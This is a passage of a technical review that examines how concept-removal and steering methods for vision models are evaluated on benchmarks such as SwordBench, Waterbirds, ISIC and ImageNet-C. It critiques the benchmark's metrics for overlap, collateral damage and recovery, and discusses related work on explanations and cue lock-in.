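| SAS | 2.92 ± 6.50 | 1.25 ± 8.64 | 2.03 ± 4.86 |
| Difference-in-means | 9.02 ± 6.67 | 4.36 ± 8.19 | 7.70 ± 10.6 |
| PCA | 12.9 ± 4.11 | 2.50 ± 1.80 | 1.91 ± 3.62 |

Nearly all the intervals for a given backbone overlap, and they are too narrow because they extend only two standard errors in each direction. With only four values, a 95% interval has to extend about 3.2. PCA's damage with DINOv2 still clearly differs from that of the first three methods after this correction, but most of the other differences could easily be due to chance. With CLIP, the SVM and difference-in-means have nearly the same results, although they were more than 17 points apart on CelebA.

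The samples are also small. Each artifact is absent from 230 to 479 test images, so select-and-project's 0.62 for SigLIP amounts to one to three images per artifact.

The entry for SAS with CLIP, 1.25 ± 8.64, shows a more serious problem. For four values that are all zero or positive, two standard errors can be at most twice the average, which happens when three of the values are zero. An average of 1.25 would then allow a margin of at most 2.50, so removal must have lowered accuracy for some artifacts and raised it for others. Zaigrajew and colleagues report CD as an absolute value, so this entry must be the absolute value of an average in which gains and losses partly cancelled. The signed average could equally well be an improvement of 1.25 points.

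By the same test, SAE-AurA's 0.43 for SigLIP and select-and-project's values for DINOv2 and SigLIP also mix gains and losses. Some of the ISIC results that look least harmful may therefore come from edits that changed many predictions in both directions.

Gains are plausible on this dataset because the trap set reverses the link between rulers and malignancy. During training, a classifier can learn to treat a missing ruler as a sign that a lesion is benign, but about 60% of the test lesions without a ruler are malignant. Deleting the ruler information could correct some of the resulting mistakes, but the published CD would count that improvement as damage. Reporting a separate, signed value for each artifact would solve both problems.

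MS and CCR look good for most methods on ISIC. With DINOv2, the SVM has an MS of .07 and a CCR of .98, compared with .50 and .93 for difference-in-means. The scores are better than on CelebA partly because ISIC has three possible overlaps instead of 38.

### Directions that detect nothing

A vector unrelated to any concept can do very well on all three metrics. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about .04 in size, and the largest of 38 such cosines is about .08. A set of 39 random directions would therefore have an average MS of about .08, better than any method achieves on CelebA. Their CCR would be close to 1, because projecting out a nearly orthogonal vector hardly changes the scores. Their CD would usually be low too, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the task weights.

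This happened on Waterbirds. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the land direction and the second is for the water direction. All results are for DINOv2.

| Method | AUC | MS | CCR | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | .97 / .94 | −.33 | .98 / .94 | 2.55 / 1.00 |
| Difference-in-means | .92 / .84 | −.50 | .93 / .88 | 4.52 / 1.69 |
| Difference-in-medians on SAE features | .52 / .46 | −.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2.28 / 1.66 |
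| PCA | .51 / .53 | .02 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| LAT | .47 / .54 | −.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| SAE-AurA | .71 / .73 | .98 | 1.17 / 1.11 | 0.24 / 0.10 |

Difference-in-medians on SAE features cannot distinguish land from water backgrounds. Its F1 is .00 for both, so it did not correctly flag any images. Yet its two directions are almost perfectly orthogonal and have a CCR of 1.00. PCA and LAT also detect the background at about chance level, but they have perfect CCRs and do less damage than the SVM. Someone using only the overlap and damage metrics would choose PCA over a direction that detects land backgrounds with an AUC of .97.

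A minimum AUC would exclude such directions, but it would not exclude directions that detect a concept well and whose removal leaves most of the concept intact. Low damage therefore counts in a method's favour only if the concept is also harder to recover with a newly trained probe.

The CD values for Waterbirds have the same sign problem as those for ISIC. None of the 96 entries for the three backbones and sixteen methods is negative, which suggests that these are absolute values too. The test images break the link between bird and background that the classifier learned in training, so removing the background could well improve accuracy. With SigLIP, the SVM's land direction has a CD of 11.6, the largest among the linear classifiers on this dataset, and this change could be an improvement.

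### Opposite concepts

Another weakness of MS is that it uses the signed cosine. On Waterbirds, where land and water are opposites, their SVM directions have a cosine of −.70 in CLIP and −.80 in SigLIP. Since lower MS is supposed to be better, these directions would score better than an orthogonal pair.

Projecting out v_j has the same effect as projecting out its opposite, because reversing v_j changes the sign of both v_c·v_j and v_j·h in the formula for the new score and leaves their product unchanged. Removing the water direction therefore damages land detection as much as removing a direction whose cosine with land is equally large but positive. The maximum of the absolute cosines would be a better metric. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise that MS is misleading for the opposite concepts of Waterbirds, but the problem also arises on CelebA, where the directions for attributes associated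 with men tend to be opposite to those for attributes associated with women.

The cosines between the land and water directions on Waterbirds are not exactly −1 because the land directions come from photographs of landbirds and the water directions from photographs of waterbirds. If both were fitted on the same images, the two difference-in-means vectors would be exact opposites, and removing one would reduce every score along the other to zero. With SigLIP, the actual directions have a cosine of −.82 and CCRs of .92 for land and .75 for water. Both start with an AUC of .97, so the AUC falls to about .89 for land and .73 for water.

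With DINOv2, SAE-AurA's directions for land and water have a cosine of .98, although the concepts are opposites. Removing the water direction raises the AUC for land from .71 to about .83, and removing the land direction raises the AUC for water from .73 to about .81. The two vectors probably consist mostly of a shared part that is irrelevant to the background and interferes with detection, much as ears interfered with the watermark score in the invented example. Projecting out one direction would remove most of the shared part from the other, and the small remainder would be a better detector.

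This could also explain why SAE-AurA has an MS of 1.00 but does almost no damage on CelebA. If each attribute's vector consists mostly of a shared part that the man-or-woman classifier does not use, the projection removes that part and leaves most of the attribute's own information intact. The published numbers are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

### Making the directions orthogonal afterwards

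One response to overlap is to adjust the directions until it disappears. Erogullari and colleagues, who made CelebA's concept vectors almost perpendicular with little loss of AUC, do this by minimising

L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term keeps each vector close to its pattern-based solution. In the second term, the rows of C are the concept vectors, CCᵀ contains their pairwise cosines, and I is the identity matrix. Any nonzero cosine between two concepts therefore adds to the penalty. A variant multiplies the penalty by a factor β for chosen pairs, so researchers can focus on the pairs that overlap most.

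The result depends on α. Erogullari and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on CelebA with VGG16. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became orthogonal and the average AUC was slightly higher than with no penalty. At larger values, the vectors stayed orthogonal but the AUC dropped sharply. In the limit, the procedure would probably return random orthogonal vectors, so again vectors can be perfectly orthogonal and detect nothing.

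They measure orthogonality as 1 minus a concept's average absolute cosine with all other concepts. The absolute value avoids the problem with opposites, but the average can hide a near-copy. A vector identical to one of 39 others and orthogonal to the rest would still score .97. The maximum absolute cosine avoids both problems.

The average AUC also hides differences between attributes. "Pale skin" gained the most from the adjustment and "young" lost the most, while "black hair" kept its AUC even as it became more orthogonal to the rest. Some attributes associated with men improved and others got worse, and the same was true of those associated with women.

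To test whether orthogonal directions do less damage, Erogullari and colleagues trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair on altered CelebA images. They put a timestamp on 40% of blond faces and 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the two artifacts often appeared together. They then subtracted the timestamp direction from the network's activations and measured accuracy on clean images and on images that all had a timestamp.

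The original pattern-based direction slightly improved accuracy on the stamped images but greatly reduced it on clean ones. The orthogonal direction performed well on both. In heatmaps, the original direction responded to both the box and the timestamp, while the orthogonal one focused on the timestamp. This is the best evidence that separating directions can reduce damage, though it comes from one network and one artificial shortcut.

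The timestamp's overlap with blond hair may matter more in this experiment than its overlap with the box. About 15% of CelebA's training faces are blond, so at these rates roughly 93% of stamped faces would be blond, compared with 10% of unstamped ones. The difference-in-means vector for the timestamp would therefore include about 0.84 of the blond-hair vector, but only 0.4 of the box vector. Subtracting it would remove much of the information the classifier needs. Erogullari and colleagues adjusted the vectors for all 40 CelebA attributes together with the two artifacts, so the penalty also pushed the timestamp vector away from blond hair. That alone could explain most of the improvement on clean images.

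A simpler remedy would be to fit the timestamp vector on blond faces only, with boxes equally common in both groups. This would remove the influence of hair colour and boxes without assuming anything about the angles between the vectors. Comparing the two approaches would show whether the orthogonality penalty adds anything beyond better sampling.

### Should correlated concepts be orthogonal?

In the timestamp experiment, the researchers created the correlation, and there is no reason for a timestamp and a box to share a direction. Other overlaps may reflect how the backbone represents two concepts. In the original watermark example, the watermark adds (1, 0) and pointed ears add (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.6 even when the two concepts occur independently. Rotating both directions away from each other by the same angle until they are orthogonal changes the watermark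 direction to (0.95, −0.32).

| Direction removed | Length of watermark trace left | Length of ears trace left |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark's own vector, (1, 0) | 0 | 0.80 |
| The orthogonalised vector, (0.95, −0.32) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| The ideal detector, (0.8, −0.6) | 0.60 | 1 |

The orthogonalised vector does less damage to the ears, but it leaves almost a third of the watermark's effect in place. If the overlap is real, forcing the directions apart reduces collateral damage only by making the removal less complete. MS would still fall from .6 to 0, which would look like a clear improvement.

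Some concept vectors are also similar because the concepts themselves overlap. On CelebA, the vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are among the most similar, and smiling raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth. It isn't clear what it would mean to remove a smile without affecting the cheeks or the mouth. Labels can also contradict each other by definition, as "goatee" and "no beard" presumably do, and opposite directions are then correct. In ImageNet-C, the SVM direction for shot noise has an MS of .98 with CLIP. Its nearest neighbour is probably Gaussian noise, which also makes images grainy, so the high value may reflect a real visual similarity.

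Refitting each vector with the other attribute held fixed, such as fitting the necktie vector only on men without moustaches, can test why the two vectors overlap. If most of the similarity disappears, it came from sampling, and the refitted vectors are the better choice. If it persists, the backbone probably represents the concepts in overlapping ways, and an orthogonality penalty would make the vectors less accurate. Precise removal doesn't require orthogonal vectors, since LEACE achieves it in the original watermark example despite the cosine of .6.

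## Testing whether predictions recover

Most users want an edit to restore correct predictions on images that contain the concept. An edit can fail to do this even if it does no harm on clean images. The watermark and corruption experiments can test whether predictions recover because every altered photograph has a clean copy.

### Measuring the recovery

*Steering disparity* (SD) is the share of the lost accuracy that is still missing after the removal:

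SD = (clean accuracy − marked accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − marked accuracy before removal)

An SD of 0 means full recovery, 1 means the removal did not help, and anything above 1 means it made the predictions worse. Removing a random direction would usually give an SD of about 1.

With CLIP and the word "husky", the classifier labels 21 fewer of the 50 test cats correctly when they are marked, so each photograph changes SD by 1/21, or about .05. Suppose it labels 48 clean cats and 27 marked ones correctly, and 40 marked ones correctly after the removal. SD is then (48 − 40)/(48 − 27) = .38.

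The same .38 can come from two different failures. The watermark may still be influencing the classifier, or the edit may have removed the watermark but also damaged the information about cats. In the second case, editing the clean cats would lower their score to 40 as well. SD can't distinguish these cases because it compares edited marked images with unedited clean ones. Measuring accuracy on edited clean cats would split the numerator into two parts:

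(clean − edited clean) + (edited clean − edited marked)

The first part is damage and the second is the watermark's remaining influence. Zaigrajew and colleagues report damage separately as collateral damage (CD), but they apparently calculate it over all 500 clean test photographs, since the values tend to come in steps of 0.2 points, or one photograph in 500. If removal caused the model to misclassify eight more cat photographs, CD would be only 1.6 points, even though accuracy on cats would have fallen by 16 points.

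### Results on watermarks

The table gives SD for directions fitted on pairs from all ten classes. The headings show how many correct predictions the watermark costs.

| Method | CLIP, "husky" on cats (21) | SigLIP, "husky" on cats (8) | CLIP, "church" on goldfish (12) | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | .83 | .39 | .43 | .69 |
| Logistic regression | .67 | .49 | .32 | .66 |
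| Select-and-project | .75 | .65 | .60 | .66 |
| SAS | .23 | .32 | .07 | .49 |
| AurA | .23 | .11 | .08 | .49 |
| SAE-AurA | .33 | .24 | .50 | .66 |
| Difference-in-means | .40 | .11 | .17 | .19 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE features | .95 | .24 | .38 | .56 |
| Difference-in-medians | .30 | .09 | .17 | .15 |
| PCA | .18 | 3.6 | .13 | 2.6 |
| LAT | .00 | .04 | .00 | .15 |

In the first column, the SVM leaves about 17 of the 21 lost predictions unrecovered, difference-in-means leaves about eight, SAS about five and LAT none. However, LAT is a much weaker detector than the SVM.

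Difference-in-means also does better than the SVM and logistic regression in the other three columns, as the theory suggests. Select-and-project recovers little in this test. It did almost no damage on CelebA with CLIP and SigLIP, but that may be partly because it removes little of each concept.

Comparing the two versions of difference-in-means shows how the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error hurts results. Both versions detect "husky" in CLIP with an AUC of .98, but using SAE features raises SD from .40 to .95. The reconstruction probably leaves out part of the watermark.

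PCA works fairly well with CLIP and very badly with SigLIP. An SD of 3.6 for "husky" means edited marked cats score about 58 points below unedited clean ones. PCA's CD in this case is 8.8 points, or 44 of the 500 clean photographs. If most of those are cats, damage from the edit, rather than the watermark, could explain most of the loss.

These figures are less precise than they look. With SigLIP and "church", one photograph changes SD by about .17, and the values .15, .49 and .66 correspond to roughly one, three and four goldfish photographs. The published margins of error cover five runs on the same test photographs, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary with other photographs of cats or goldfish. Even when 21 out of 21 predictions recover, the true failure rate could be up to about 13%.

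### Why LAT might work

SwordBench's version of LAT probably subtracts the average difference between marked and clean copies before finding the main axis. If it didn't, it should detect the watermark about as well as difference-in-means, but for "husky" on CLIP its AUC is .83, compared with .98 for difference-in-means. After the subtraction, LAT would find the axis along which the watermark's effect varies most between photographs.

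That could happen to be the axis that matters to the classifier. The word may shift some photographs strongly towards "husky" and barely affect others, and removing this axis would help most where the shift is largest. This is a guess, but it would explain a puzzling result. When Zaigrajew and colleagues fitted LAT on goldfish alone, its direction for CLIP had an AUC of .55, barely above chance, yet removing it recovered 80% of the lost accuracy. A quick test would be to compute the cosine between the LAT and difference-in-means directions.

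The goldfish results also qualify Zaigrajew and colleagues' claim that only LAT consistently achieves optimal recovery on watermarks. When they fitted the directions only on goldfish, LAT had an SD of .20 with CLIP, while logistic regression, SAS and PCA all reached .00. With SigLIP, LAT had an SD of .42 and SAS had .02.

Fitting on the affected class helped the trained classifiers in all eight combinations of method, backbone and word. For "husky" on SigLIP, for example, the SD of logistic regression fell from .49 to .09. But fitting this way requires knowing which class the watermark affects.

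### Without true pairs

Placing the word on different photographs is the more realistic test. The next table shows how many of the 47 lost predictions, counted across both backbones and both words, are estimated to remain lost after removal.

| Method | Fitted on true pairs | Fitted on different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 1 | more than 100 |
| AurA | 10 | 10 |
| Difference-in-medians | 10 | 11 |
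| SAS | 11 | 9 |
| Difference-in-means | 12 | 12 |
| Logistic regression | 26 | 18 |
| Linear SVM | 30 | 24 |
| Select-and-project | 32 | 29 |
| PCA | 50 | 53 |

Without true pairs, LAT's SD rises to 1.3 for "husky" on CLIP and 3.1 on SigLIP. For "church" on CLIP it reaches 3.6, so accuracy on the edited goldfish is about 86 points below the clean level. Without true pairs, LAT's direction mostly reflects differences between the objects, and removing it deletes information the classifier needs.

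The other methods hardly depend on pairing. AurA, SAS, difference-in-means and difference-in-medians leave between 9 and 12 predictions unrecovered, which is too small a difference to choose among them. All four recover clearly more than the SVM and select-and-project. For a user with labels but no clean copies, AurA may be the safest of the four, because the other three did much more damage on CelebA.

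### Noise and blur

On ImageNet-C, most methods detect the noise or blur almost perfectly, with AUCs close to 1, but recover little of the accuracy.

| Method | CLIP, noise | CLIP, blur | DINOv2, noise | DINOv2, blur | SigLIP, noise | SigLIP, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | .86 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Difference-in-means | .82 | 1.15 | .97 | 1.03 | .96 | .91 |
| AurA | .94 | 1.18 | 1.0 | 1.04 | .96 | .81 |
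| Select-and-project | .91 | 1.15 | 1.0 | .94 | .97 | .95 |
| PCA | .70 | 1.12 | 2.3 | 1.29 | .93 | .91 |
| LAT | 1.4 | 2.67 | 1.1 | .98 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues state that PCA achieves optimal recovery on ImageNet-C. At most, this can mean that PCA did better than the other methods, since even its best result, 0.70 for CLIP with shot noise, leaves 70% of the loss in place. PCA has the lowest SD in three of the six columns, but in one of these, CLIP with glass blur, all sixteen methods reduced accuracy and PCA reduced it the least. With DINOv2, PCA has the highest SD of all the methods for both corruptions. Zaigrajew and colleagues also describe PCA as consistently having the lowest collateral damage (CD), but on DINOv2 with shot noise its CD is 0.40, while almost every other method has a CD of 0.

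Predictions may recover poorly because corruption destroys detail that no projection can restore. Corruption could also spread its effect over many directions, so that the information survives but a single projection removes too little of the effect to correct the error. Setting the component along the direction to zero is unlikely to be the main problem, because the same edit barely changes accuracy on clean photographs.

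Training a new classifier on the unedited representations of corrupted photographs would help separate these explanations. If it labelled new corrupted photographs about as accurately as clean ones, the representations would still contain the information. If it did no better than the original classifier, the information would probably be gone, or at least hard to extract. The PCA result for CLIP shows that some of what was lost to shot noise can be recovered.

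### Retraining after removal

All these tests keep the downstream classifier fixed. On CounterAnimal, Zaigrajew and colleagues instead project all the background directions out of CLIP's representations and train a new classifier on the result. They compare its accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds to that of a classifier trained on the original representations.

| Method | AUC for backgrounds | Change in accuracy, points |
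|---|---|---|
| AurA | .97 | +2.4 |
| Difference-in-medians | .96 | +2.2 |
| L1 logistic regression on SAE features | .99 | +2.1 |
| Linear SVM | 1.00 | +1.9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | +1.6 |
| Difference-in-means | .97 | +1.4 |
| Select-and-project | .97 | +1.1 |
| SAS | .91 | +0.2 |
| PCA | .73 | −0.7 |
| LAT | .60 | −1.8 |

The two weakest detectors in the table lower accuracy, but among directions with an AUC of at least .96, a higher AUC does not come with a larger gain. The test set has 4,679 photographs, so AurA's gain is about 112 more correct answers, about 23 more than the SVM's. Zaigrajew and colleagues give no margins of error for these gains. If the two retrained classifiers disagreed on 5% of the photographs, a gap of up to about 0.65 points could easily be due to chance, and so could the actual gap of 0.5 points.

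A linear classifier trained on edited representations cannot learn to use a deleted direction, because the gradient for its weights is a weighted sum of the representations, none of which has a component along that direction. But the classifier can learn to use any background information that remains elsewhere. In CounterAnimal, that information stays useful throughout training because each animal always has the same type of background. Belrose and colleagues saw a similar effect in text, where retraining restored much of the gender gap that LEACE had reduced.

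The gains are also small in absolute terms. If the gap between common and unusual backgrounds is similar to the 14.5 points that Agarwal and colleagues found for a smaller CLIP model, a gain of 2.4 points would close about a sixth of it. But they attributed little of that gap to the background itself, so even perfect removal might not improve accuracy much more.

Two controls would make the experiment easier to interpret. The first is to retrain the original classifier from different random starting weights, which would show how much accuracy varies without any removal. The second is to delete the same number of random directions before retraining.

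### Removal as a test of what drives a prediction

Researchers also use removal to explain a prediction rather than to correct it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of concept set. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts in the vocabulary are removed.

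The concept vectors come from passing captions through CLIP's text encoder, so finding the concepts requires no labelled images. For other vision models, one learned linear map converts representations to CLIP's space and another converts them back. The experiments use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and three removal methods: LEACE, SpLiCE and a new form of orthogonal projection.

The new projection sets the scores of the removed concepts to zero and keeps the scores of all the others unchanged. With the concept vectors as the columns of C, it computes

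r = z − C G⁺(Cᵀz − t)

where z is the original representation and r the edited one. The vector t holds the target scores, G = CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse even when some concept vectors are redundant. Unlike a sequence of single projections, this removes several overlapping concepts at once without restoring part of one while removing another.

However, keeping the other scores fixed can preserve some of the removed concept's effect. In the original watermark example, where the watermark adds (1, 0) and pointed ears add (0.6, 0.8), an image with both becomes (0, 2) and an image with ears only becomes (0, 1.25). They differ because the first image's original ears score of 1.6 includes 0.6 from the watermark, which the edit preserves. Plain projection along (1, 0) would have given (0, 0.8) for both images.

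In effect, the new method measures the concept with the concept's own vector and subtracts along a direction that the other concepts do not affect. LEACE does the reverse, measuring with a detector and subtracting that vector.

The removal method greatly affects the explanations. The table gives the average number of contrastive explanations per image that Canizales and colleagues found when they searched sets of one or two concepts. RIVAL10 contains images of ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

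| Images | Orthogonal projection | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified cars (ResNet18, RIVAL10) | 3.5 | 10.4 | 258.6 |
| Misclassified trucks (ResNet18, RIVAL10) | 400.9 | 43.1 | 420.9 |
| Correctly classified cats (VGG19, RIVAL10) | 48.1 | – | 792.9 |
| Lakes classified as pasture (VGG19, EuroSAT) | 464.7 | – | 1,294.4 |

For the same car photographs and classifier, LEACE yields about 74 times as many explanations as orthogonal projection. The counts only roughly measure how strongly each method affects predictions, because the search skips every pair containing a concept that changes the prediction on its own, and each search had a ten-hour limit. Still, which concepts the classifier appears to rely on depends heavily on the removal method.

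A method may change more predictions because it removes concepts more thoroughly or because it damages other information, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A changed prediction is also not necessarily a recovered one, and there are no clean copies to compare with. Some explanations include concepts with a negative score, such as "countryside" for a ship. Removing such a concept raises its score to zero, so a changed prediction doesn't mean that the classifier detected countryside in the image.

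The SpLiCE column is empty for VGG19 because Canizales and colleagues dropped the method for that model. Rebuilding the representation from words often changed the prediction before they had removed any concept.

### Cues that spread through the network

SwordBench edits only the final representation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ask how late in a network one can still undo a cue's effect by editing the place in the image where it appeared. They run the same classifier on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. At one layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, let the network finish, and measure

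W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − cue-free score)

The scores are for the class the classifier originally predicted. If the score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it, a replacement that lowers the score to 6.4 gives W = .9, and one that lowers it only to 9.6 gives W = .1. 1 − W has the same form as SD but uses scores instead of accuracy.

The experiments use Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are misleading cues. In 86 to 93% of the image pairs, W eventually fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers, which Wang and Lu call *evidence lock-in*. Its median starting point was 57 to 66% of the way through the network.

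Some lock-in is unavoidable in a vision transformer that computes its prediction from an extra vector with no location in the image. The experiment never replaces that vector, so replacing image patches after the last layer cannot affect the prediction. The results for ResNet-50 are more informative because that network normally averages over all locations at the end. Lock-in still occurred in 91% of its pairs on Waterbirds and 86% on UrbanCars, which suggests that much of the cue's influence had moved to other parts of the image.

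Late edits can still work despite lock-in, because the lock-in finding applies to edits that target only the cue's original location. An edit to the final representation changes the whole vector, including information that has spread from that location, and LAT restored every lost prediction for CLIP this way. Lock-in is still consistent with Joseph and colleagues' finding that edits to early layers worked best on Waterbirds.

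Wang and Lu then train a small network to choose a layer for each image and reconstruct the activations that the cue's location would have had without the cue. They measure accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and cue. They also measure how far the predicted probabilities remain from the cue-free ones, dividing the distance after correction by the distance before it, so lower is better.

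| Method | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars, remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | .89 | 47.7% | .92 |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | .64 | 68.9% | .70 |
| Removing the cue from the image | 85.7% | .36 | 63.8% | .41 |
| Correction at one fixed layer | 91.4% | .27 | 73.9% | .30 |
| Correction at a chosen layer | 93.8% | .14 | 77.3% | .17 |

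GroupDRO, which trains the classifier to do well on the group where it performs worst, nearly matches fixed-layer correction on Waterbirds accuracy, but the cue's remaining influence is more than twice as large. Accuracy can recover while the predicted probabilities still depend on the cue. SD would not show this because it is based only on the number of correct answers. SwordBench could easily add a comparison of the probabilities for each marked photograph with those for its clean copy.

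The influence scale calls for some caution because the published Waterbirds values don't match its definition. A classifier with no correction should score exactly 1, and one that receives the cue-free image should score exactly 0, but the published values are .89 and .36. Using a different procedure to remove cues at test time could explain the .36 but not the .89.

The correction also needs a mask showing where the cue is, and training the correction requires matched images without the cue. A program that adds a watermark to images could supply both. A ruler beside a mole has a clear location, but someone would have to create the matching image without the ruler. An attribute such as "young" has no separate location to mask.
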